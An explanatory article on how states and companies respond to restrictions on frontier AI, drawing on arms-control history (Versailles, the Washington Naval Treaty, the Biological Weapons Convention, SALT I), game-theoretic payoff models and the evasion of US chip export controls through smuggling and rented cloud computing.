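# How rivals respond to restrictions on frontier AI

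## Restrictions on frontier AI and the ways a rival can answer them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments restrict it to keep a foreign rival from gaining a military or economic lead, or to limit the harm the models could do, and companies sometimes restrict themselves. A restriction's effect depends on how the other side responds. A country that loses access to chips can smuggle them or learn to do without them. A company can use a competitor's pause to overtake it. Strategists worked on a similar problem in the early nuclear age, and much of the vocabulary for it dates from around 1960.

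A developer of frontier models needs chips, data, research ideas and skilled people. The chips supply compute, the computing capacity used for training runs and inference. A training run produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it.

Chips are the easiest of these inputs for a government to restrict. They are physical goods, few firms can make the best ones, and a large training run needs a great many in one place. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect rival intelligence services to spot the construction of the necessary data centres fairly easily, though they concede that this could change if developers learn to spread a run over many sites or to train with far less compute. Data is harder to restrict because much of it is public and copying it is easy. Ideas spread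 through papers and through researchers who change jobs. A government can classify research, refuse visas or forbid its experts to work abroad, but doing so may slow its own laboratories.

A developer can also withhold the finished model by refusing customers in a given country and keeping the weights secret. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, which is then called "open-weight". Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to electricity and doubt that any regime could stop its spread. They write about military AI, and they include limits on computing hardware among the possible ways to check that states keep an agreement.

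### Kinds of restriction and kinds of response

| Restriction | Example | Who counts as the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of inputs to a foreign rival | The United States limits which AI chips its firms may sell to buyers in China | The state that loses access, and its companies |
| Rules on domestic developers | A law demands safety tests for every model above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation | Developers abroad, whom the law does not reach |
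| Voluntary restraint by a company | A company puts off a release until its safeguards work | Every other developer, at home or abroad |
| Mutual limit between states | Two governments agree to cap the size of training runs | Each party to the other, and any state that stays outside |

These cases differ in whether the rival agreed to the restriction. A state denied access to chips never agreed to go without them, so it breaks no promise by getting them another way. Foreign competitors of a company restrained by regulation or by its own choice need only carry on as before. States can cheat, in the strict sense, only when they have agreed to a mutual limit. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) sorts military agreements by the stage at which they apply. Some block access to a technology, while others ban a weapon, cap its numbers or regulate its use. Chip denial resembles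 the agreements that block access, except that the state denied chips has not agreed to it.

A rival may comply with a restriction, most likely when it would give up little by doing so or when a breach would provoke retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." A company that delays a product is under milder pressure than an army in combat, but it also has to consider whether anyone will follow its example.

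Evasion means doing what a restriction forbids while hiding it, or reaching the same end by a route that the restriction does not cover. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany released it from canisters at Ypres, which stayed within the letter of the rule. A company that buys forbidden chips through a front firm, or rents them in a third country, does something similar. Substitution moves the effort to an unrestricted activity that serves the same purpose, such as designing models that need fewer chips or making chips domestically. In practice, evasion and substitution overlap. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can replace expensive research and can also break the terms on which a company sells access.

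A rival can also retaliate in another area, for instance by withholding minerals that chip makers need, to make the restriction too damaging to maintain. If one side is restraining itself, the other can openly race ahead. It can also profess restraint while preparing a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a decisive advantage. A secret breakout becomes apparent only when the advantage is nearly complete.

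A rival can go further and sabotage the other side's project instead of advancing its own. Katzke and Futerman consider a race for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if such a system would give its first owner military dominance, a trailing state has strong reason to steal the leader's model weights and keep pace. If good security rules out theft, the trailing state has reason to attack the project before it is finished, by cyberattack or a limited strike. Better security may therefore raise the risk of war. The argument depends on the system giving its owner dominance and on the trailing state knowing that it would. The evidence that a trailing state would use force is thin, because it comes from a war game in which runners-up regularly ended in open conflict, and players risk nothing by ordering a strike.

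### Deterrence, the security dilemma and arms control

A government that wants to prevent these responses will usually turn to deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act. Deterrence by denial convinces the rival that the attempt would fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it would lose more than it gained even if the attempt succeeded. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the two forms to Glenn Snyder's work of 1961. Customs checks that caught most smuggled shipments would deter chip smuggling by denial, and a threat to cut a smuggler's bank off from the dollar would deter it by punishment.

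*What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how to prevent attacks on distant allies, counts economic sanctions and diplomatic exclusion as deterrent threats alongside military ones. It argues that threats work better when combined with steps that make the unwanted act less necessary. Deterrence depends on how the rival sees its own position, and the study concludes that it fails as often because an aggressor is paranoid and desperate as because it is opportunistic. The study's cases concern territory, and a decision to train a model in secret may follow a different pattern. The finding still matters for chip denial, because a state that believes it is being shut out of a decisive technology has less to lose by responding recklessly.

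That belief can take hold even when nobody intends harm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any such navy could also raid Germany's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, British ministers concluded that it could only be meant for use against Britain. An American limit on chip sales can create the same kind of suspicion. Officials in Washington may want only to preserve a margin of safety, but planners in Beijing still have to consider what that margin would allow the United States to do.

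The security dilemma does the most harm when leaders do not recognise it. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression and that any nation which objected was showing a guilty conscience. By that reasoning, every protest confirms that the protester is a threat. British governments in the 1930s made the opposite mistake when they took Hitler for an insecure leader with limited grievances and tried, unsuccessfully, to conciliate him. A rival's anger at a restriction is therefore poor evidence of whether its intentions are hostile.

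Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that the military relation with potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides want to avoid a war that neither seeks, to spend less on the competition and to limit the damage if war comes. Schelling and Halperin saw arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to serve these shared interests, and as part of military strategy. It need not reduce weapons. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling wanted retaliatory forces to become more secure, so that neither side would feel pressed to strike first. Donald Brennan, another strategist of the period, held that controls must remove more danger than they add, a test that applies just as well to AI.

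### The gain from cheating alone

Shared interests do not guarantee cooperation. Suppose countries A and B can each hold back from building a more powerful AI system or race to build it. The numbers below are invented, with higher numbers being better and A's result first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a mutual race (1 each). But if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Planners can also end up in a race because they overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards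 the Persian-Afghan border before Russia did. The memorandum compared a British line, a Russian line and one from each side, and recommended building, but it left out the possibility that neither country would build.

Detection can change A's choice if B responds in time. Let *p* be the probability that B discovers A's secret project and catches up before A's lead becomes decisive, leaving A with 1 instead of 4. The expected result of cheating is then 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Cheating is worse than restraint once *p* exceeds one third. Since *p* covers both discovery and timely response, the time available to respond, called the response window, matters as much as the quality of the inspectors. If B has a 90 per cent chance of discovering the project but only a 30 per cent chance of responding in time once it does, *p* is 27 per cent and cheating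 is still better for A, with an expected result of 3.19.

Even when *p* is high, restraint is not safe, because A still does better to race if it expects B to race. Detection adds a second stable outcome, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to. Jervis lists four things that make this outcome more likely: larger gains from cooperation, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, greater harm from deadlock, and less harm from being cheated. The last is especially important because a state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. For this reason, opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued that the American lead was wide enough to let the Soviet Union move first.

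Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. A race could lead to war, loss of control over the system, or a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country, so a state gains less from racing alone than from mutual restraint, even if nobody catches it. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival is holding back too, so rough verification would be enough.

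The conclusion depends on how leaders judge the payoffs. For a president who thinks loss of control unlikely and the prize enormous, the payoffs in the first table still apply. A government that fears the technology may still build it. In the paper's example, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system but builds it anyway, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one otherwise.

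Both models assume that the injured side will act on what it learns. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this assumption was the weak point of the whole debate. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he took up the problem in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out Iklé's answer.

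Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people soon forget, and not much more of economic sanctions unless military measures backed them. He divided military measures into restorative ones, which bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than that. Restoration alone is a weak threat, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the violator gains if the cheating succeeds and otherwise returns to where it started.

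The payoff table shows when he is right. Resumed racing leaves a detected cheat with a payoff of 1. That is a real loss if mutual restraint was worth 3, but if it was worth only 1.5, cheating is still the better choice until *p* reaches five sixths. If punishment pushes the cheat's payoff down to −2 and restraint is worth 3, a *p* of just over one sixth is enough to deter. Punishment also hurts the punisher. Iklé wrote that the injured side must be ready for a "double sacrifice", a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper arms competition, and he doubted that governments would risk their other long-term policies over a violation that had already happened.

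Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States had since joined, many of them with inspectorates or standing commissions that Iklé had not foreseen. Some states had nevertheless signed intending to cheat. Allies often distrusted American evidence of violations, and governments were reluctant to punish violations that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. It had also become harder to define a violation. Iklé had in mind a ban on nuclear tests, where a state either tests or does not, but the later rules on biological weapons permit defensive work and leave in place a civilian industry that a state could turn to weapons. A limit on AI training would also leave civilian capacity in place. Data centres that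 serve ordinary customers one month could train a forbidden model the next, and inspectors who see enough to rule that out may also see things that their hosts need to keep secret.

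## What states did under arms limits before AI

After the First World War, the victorious Allies imposed arms limits on Germany. States at peace negotiated three later limits, on warships, germ weapons and nuclear missiles. States that disliked these limits hid forbidden work, redesigned weapons to comply with the letter of the rules, switched to weapons the rules didn't cover, or abandoned the limits. Before that happened, the limits all achieved something, and some achieved a good deal.

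### The Versailles limits on Germany

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men, dissolved its General Staff and barred Germany from having tanks, submarines, chemical weapons and military aircraft. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country at any time. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) puts the number of inspections between 1919 and 1927 at 33,381. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly 6 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. An Allied threat in 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, sped up the destruction of weapons. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, the German authorities turned to passive resistance and the inspections stopped for almost two years.

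Marshal Foch, the French commander, had also wanted to control German military spending, but the negotiators left this out, so the German army could still pay for research. It did the forbidden research in Soviet Russia, the only other large European state as hostile to the post-war order as Germany was. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes how the two armies ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school at Kazan and two chemical weapons sites from the mid-1920s. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers lived at Lipetsk over the years, and most of Germany's aircraft makers sent prototypes there for testing. At Kazan, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested tank designs that led to the Panzers I to IV. The German army paid for part of this work with money it hid from its own government.

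The Allies had warning. *Arms in Germany* (1925), published in the Auckland Star that June, carried a Reuter summary of an inspectors' report that accused Germany of hiding weapons and secretly giving young men military training. According to Tanner, a general inspection had by then found Germany complying with 95 per cent of the terms. Because of the remaining 5 per cent, the Allies delayed a promised withdrawal of troops from the Rhineland. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed a larger secret, Germany's work in Russia, using details that the owner of the Junkers aircraft company had leaked to members of the German parliament. The German government fell, but the bases in Russia expanded, and within two months the Allies had closed their inspectorate in Germany.

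The Allies had reasons to overlook Germany's violations. The Locarno agreements of December 1925 had eased relations with Germany, and a British member of the inspectorate later described its withdrawal as a concession made to secure Locarno. Johnson adds that American leaders were indifferent, that British leaders sympathised with Germany and that France could not act alone. TIME's *Momentous Transition*, written at the time, described the decision as acceptance of a "practical minimum" of German armament, enough to keep France safe. In their final report, which Johnson quotes, the inspectors claimed that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

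At sea, Germany exploited the wording of the rule. Article 190 limited any new armoured ship to 10,000 tons, which its drafters expected to produce something slow or weak. *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the U.S. State Department's annotated text of the treaty, explains how German designers saved weight with methods such as an electrically welded hull and used the saved weight for guns and armour. The resulting *Deutschland* class, launched from 1931, became known as "pocket battleships". According to the State Department, the ships stayed within the limit, but naval reference works list the finished vessels at somewhat more than 10,000 tons, so Germany probably concealed a little of their weight. Tanner notes that the treaty did not limit the calibre of the guns, and that Britain was worried but took no steps to stop the ships.

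The Treaty of Versailles set detailed limits on guns but did not mention rockets, which had little military use in 1919. The German army therefore broke no limit on them when it began researching rockets around 1930. It hired the young engineer Wernher von Braun in 1932, and his work led to the V-2 missile of the Second World War.

Under Hitler, Germany went from secretly breaking the Versailles limits to openly defying them. Krupp at first disguised its mass production of tanks as tractor production, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brueckeberg (October 1, 1935)*. But in March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and brought back conscription. Britain responded in June by agreeing to a German navy 35 per cent the size of its own, with a higher share for submarines, which Versailles had banned altogether. In effect,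 Britain replaced a limit it would not enforce with one it hoped Germany would accept. Germany renounced the new limit less than four years later.

Historians disagree about how much the secret work mattered. In the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance that laid groundwork* (2021), Johnson argues that Germany could not have started the war without it. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the illegally trained troops, who would not have matched France's standing army even if Germany had mobilised them all, and he gives more weight to the forbidden research and testing. Richard Shuster, in *German Disarmament After World War I* (2006), argues that the inspectors did destroy Germany's ability to threaten its neighbours. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the treaty removed Germany's weapons for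 about fifteen years but not its knowledge of how to make better ones. When the inspectors left in 1927, Germany had almost no heavy weapons, but it had engineers, designs and prototypes. Hitler still took six years to build a force of nearly 4 million men, and for most of that time he was rearming openly and Britain and France could have tried to stop him.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop a race in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. They abandoned their building programmes, scrapped many existing ships and accepted a ceiling on total tonnage. The treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these totals:

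| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships to 35,000 tons each and their guns to 16 inches. Japan accepted a total capital ship tonnage three-fifths that of the United States. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw this as an advantage because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific. A weaker state can want a limit, and have good reason to keep it, because the limit holds back a stronger state.

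The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but, unlike with battleships, not how many a navy could build. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, and all five navies were soon building cruisers of about that size. The size limit had become the standard design, and competition had shifted to cruisers without breaking the treaty. Something similar happened with carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, the signatories had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly begun on their carrier allowances, and each could convert two capital-ship hulls into carriers. The United States used this provision to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*.

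Other governments could see the new cruisers without spies, but limiting them required another agreement. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to produce one. In 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France and Italy did not accept those caps.

Japan had grown dissatisfied with the 5:3 ratio, and it withdrew openly instead of cheating. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving both treaties. The United States, Britain and France signed a new agreement in 1936 that limited the size of ships but no longer their number, and that allowed a party to exceed the limits if its security required it. By 1938 the American, British and French naval authorities had concluded that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to give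 any information, and the three governments raised their own ceiling to 45,000 tons. They still underestimated Japan, whose *Yamato*, begun in 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons. A government outside a treaty has no obligation to report its shipbuilding, so Japan's exit removed the others' knowledge of its plans as well as the limits on its fleet.

Even so, the treaty ended an expensive battleship race and kept it from restarting for more than a decade. It did so without inspectors, largely because battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch.

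### The Biological Weapons Convention

Germ weapons lack that visibility. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official keepers, had a veto.

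Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines that became the core of the largest germ weapons programme in history. The cover worked because making vaccines and making germ weapons take much the same equipment, such as fermenters for growing bacteria.

The first strong evidence came from an accident. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The question stayed open until after the Soviet collapse, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow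 strip downwind of the laboratory, and the team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that an airborne release had caused the outbreak.

Governments had learned more from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private and did not publish what they knew. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on visits to one another's sites, but these tapered off and ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

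The Soviet Union had concealed its biological weapons programme for almost two decades, through a public accident and an accusation by the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The United States had in fact given up its offensive programme in 1969, but with no inspections on either side, Soviet scientists could not tell whether it had done so or was still running the programme in secret.

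The Biological Weapons Convention achieved least in the most important case, the Soviet Union, whose germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did make such weapons illegitimate, so the Soviet Union had to hide its programme and Yeltsin had to disown it, but this was a modest result given the programme's size.

### SALT I

In 1972, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to limit things that satellites could photograph. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which had begun in 1969, produced SALT I. It comprised a treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles and a five-year Interim Agreement freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes in submarines). Lamberth and Scharre note that each side relied on its own intelligence to check compliance. They also explain that Cold War treaties often limited missiles when the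 real worry was the payload, because the missile was easier to see.

The United States and the Soviet Union both kept within the launcher limits but added warheads. Engineers had by then learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States eventually put 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into silos that had held single-warhead missiles, which raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650. The Soviet Union began to deploy multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. By the end of the decade both arsenals had far more warheads than in 1972.

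The Soviet Union also built up to the limits of the agreement's wording. The agreement barred either side from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what counted as heavy. American officials put their own definition on record, and the Soviet side declined to accept it. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its older light missiles with the much larger SS-19. American critics called this a violation, although it conflicted more clearly with the American interpretation than with the agreement itself.

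Multiple warheads were hardly a secret, since the United States had deployed them before the signing and could observe Soviet missile tests. The two countries responded by negotiating further limits. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have capped the number of missiles with multiple warheads, and the START treaty of 1991 counted warheads and added on-site inspections. Meanwhile, the freeze had stopped the growth in Soviet launchers, and the limits on missile defence had removed one reason to build more warheads. According to Lamberth and Scharre, such complicated agreements survived partly because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied to construction in peacetime.

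### Whether past cheating predicts cheating on AI limits

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". They say American firms and officials would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. They see the same pattern in Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

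The paper cites no Chinese document or statement as evidence of China's intention. It relies on the historical parallel and on China's conduct under trade agreements, which it presents as a record of taking the benefits and avoiding the obligations. The parallel holds in part, since the Allies knew of German violations and lost the will to act, which is the failure Iklé warned about. The paper does not mention Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which would have supported its argument better than Soviet nuclear arms control does. In that case the Soviet government freely signed a treaty banning such weapons and broke it on an enormous scale.

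Their explanation does not fit Versailles well. Germany was a democracy with courts, an elected parliament and a free press when it trained pilots at Lipetsk, and its army deceived its own ministers. Those institutions helped expose the secret, and the exposure brought down a government, but the cheating continued. Lamberth and Scharre offer some support for the idea that democracies find it harder to abandon a promise. They write that domestic institutions can keep a democracy to a treaty even after its opponent has broken it. But this is a tendency, and the 1920s show that a determined army can get around it. The paper also leaves out lawful ways of defeating a limit. Under the Washington and SALT agreements, democracies built cruisers and added warheads as readily as their rivals did.

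In these cases, a state's form of government predicts compliance less well than whether outsiders could see what was limited and whether they were ready to act on what they saw. The best evidence is the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which under the same leaders largely kept to limits on launchers that American satellites could count but ignored a ban on germ weapons that nobody could check. Four cases cannot prove a rule, and successful cheating may never have come to light. But these cases do not support forecasting compliance from the character of the state alone.

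Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China trails in frontier models and chips, and so gains from anything that slows the leader. This argument is more persuasive than their first, but it does not imply cheating. Katō reasoned similarly in 1921, and Japan stayed in the treaty for more than a decade.

The most important question is which of the old limits an AI agreement would resemble. Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors could not usefully check computing hours, model weights or engineering talent, though they say an AI model largely wrote the section that makes this argument. Model weights and talent are indeed like germ cultures, which are harder to inspect than missile silos. A cap on large data centres would be more like SALT I, because the buildings are hard to hide. It would probably also share SALT's weakness, as developers would work to get more capability from each permitted chip,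 just as missile designers got more warheads from each permitted launcher. A compute threshold would encourage developers to build models that fall just below it, much as the 10,000-ton limit encouraged Germany to build the pocket battleship. A state could also train a model in another country's data centres, as Germany used Soviet airfields.

Other features of the German case apply less well to AI. Germany had no part in negotiating Versailles and resented it from the start, whereas China would have to agree to a limit on AI. China would also give up more by complying than a state that left a battleship unbuilt, because the same models would serve its civilian economy. The largest difference is speed. After the designs had matured at Kazan, Germany still needed years of visible factory work to turn them into an army. A developer can copy finished weights onto existing machines, and Lamberth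 and Scharre point out that a state could change its software as soon as inspectors had left. A government facing a secret AI project might not have the years to respond that the Allies had, and failed to use, in the 1930s.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should give up on treaties and deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. Washington would then avoid the risk of keeping a promise that Beijing broke, but it would still face evasion. Their paper lists smuggled servers and rented cloud computing among the leaks in existing controls.

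## Chip export controls: smuggling and rented computing in third countries

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. Chinese companies have got round the controls mainly by buying restricted chips through intermediaries, which breaks American law, and by renting such chips in data centres outside China, which American officials generally treated as legal until November 2026.

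### Controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, released the first broad rule on chip exports. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that the rule covered advanced computing chips and computers that contain them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, could no longer sell its A100 and H100 in China without a licence. The limits depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data with one another, so Nvidia instead sold versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800.

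In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to catch the A800 and H800. It also barred exports of chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. These controls targeted China's ability to make its own chips.

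In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It had imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April but lifted it in July. By then China's government had its own reasons to discourage purchases of the chip.

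In January 2026 the US government went further and agreed to consider licences for the H200. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, written while the decision was pending, rated that chip almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything Chinese companies could make. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, lists the conditions: exporters had to show that American buyers would not face shortages, Chinese customers had to adopt compliance procedures, and the chips had to pass independent testing in the United States. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that shipments of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted by late November.

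### How chips reach China, and how many

Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale. A company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers, apparently for its own data centre, and then passes them to brokers who ship them to China. The seller may know nothing about the scheme, or some of its employees may be involved. Reselling the chips inside China is legal, so dealers there can advertise. In 2024, reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found dozens of dealers, some with a handful of chips and others discussing orders for thousands.

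Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public study of chip smuggling, collects the known cases. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025. For the rest, they rely partly on the argument that the front company had nowhere to put so many machines.

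The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20. The most popular was the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family, which is far more powerful than the H20. Once the H20 could no longer be bought legally, buyers who were going to break the rules anyway had good reason to get a better chip.

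Epoch AI measures the trade in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. It estimates the total in two ways. The first method starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false reports and failed shipments, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each probably sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

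The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute at the time, not counting the compute it rented abroad. The table compares this with two earlier estimates, one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank CNAS and one by Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | 90% range |
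|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These figures share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same estimate. A mistake about how much a typical dealer sells would affect all three.

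Customs records offer a more independent check. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of short analyses, Isabel Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap if exporters hid the shipments from Malaysian customs and importers declared them in China, where they were legal. The gap does not prove large-scale smuggling, because trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

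### Renting the chips instead

A company that rents computing power sends its data and software to a data centre, perhaps in Malaysia, and gets the results back over the internet without ever taking possession of a chip. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but a data centre owner who could serve Chinese customers from Malaysia had little need to risk smuggling.

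Renting computing, unlike smuggling chips, appeared to be allowed by a gap in the export rules. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" in China but did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and adds that BIS had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control rentals.

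According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says the gap was smaller than it seemed because the 2023 wording always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. The bureau has invited firms that thought otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. The earlier advice makes it hard to treat companies that relied on it as smugglers, although a court might still side with BIS.

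Rentals are at least as hard to count as smuggled chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rentals. One analyst added up the supply of chips, another worked backwards from what Chinese models would need, and their results nearly matched. Even so, ChinaTalk considered the estimate reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of rentals and smuggling.

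In April, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. Its November article, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, lowered the estimate to about a fifth. Rentals make up a larger share, a third or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

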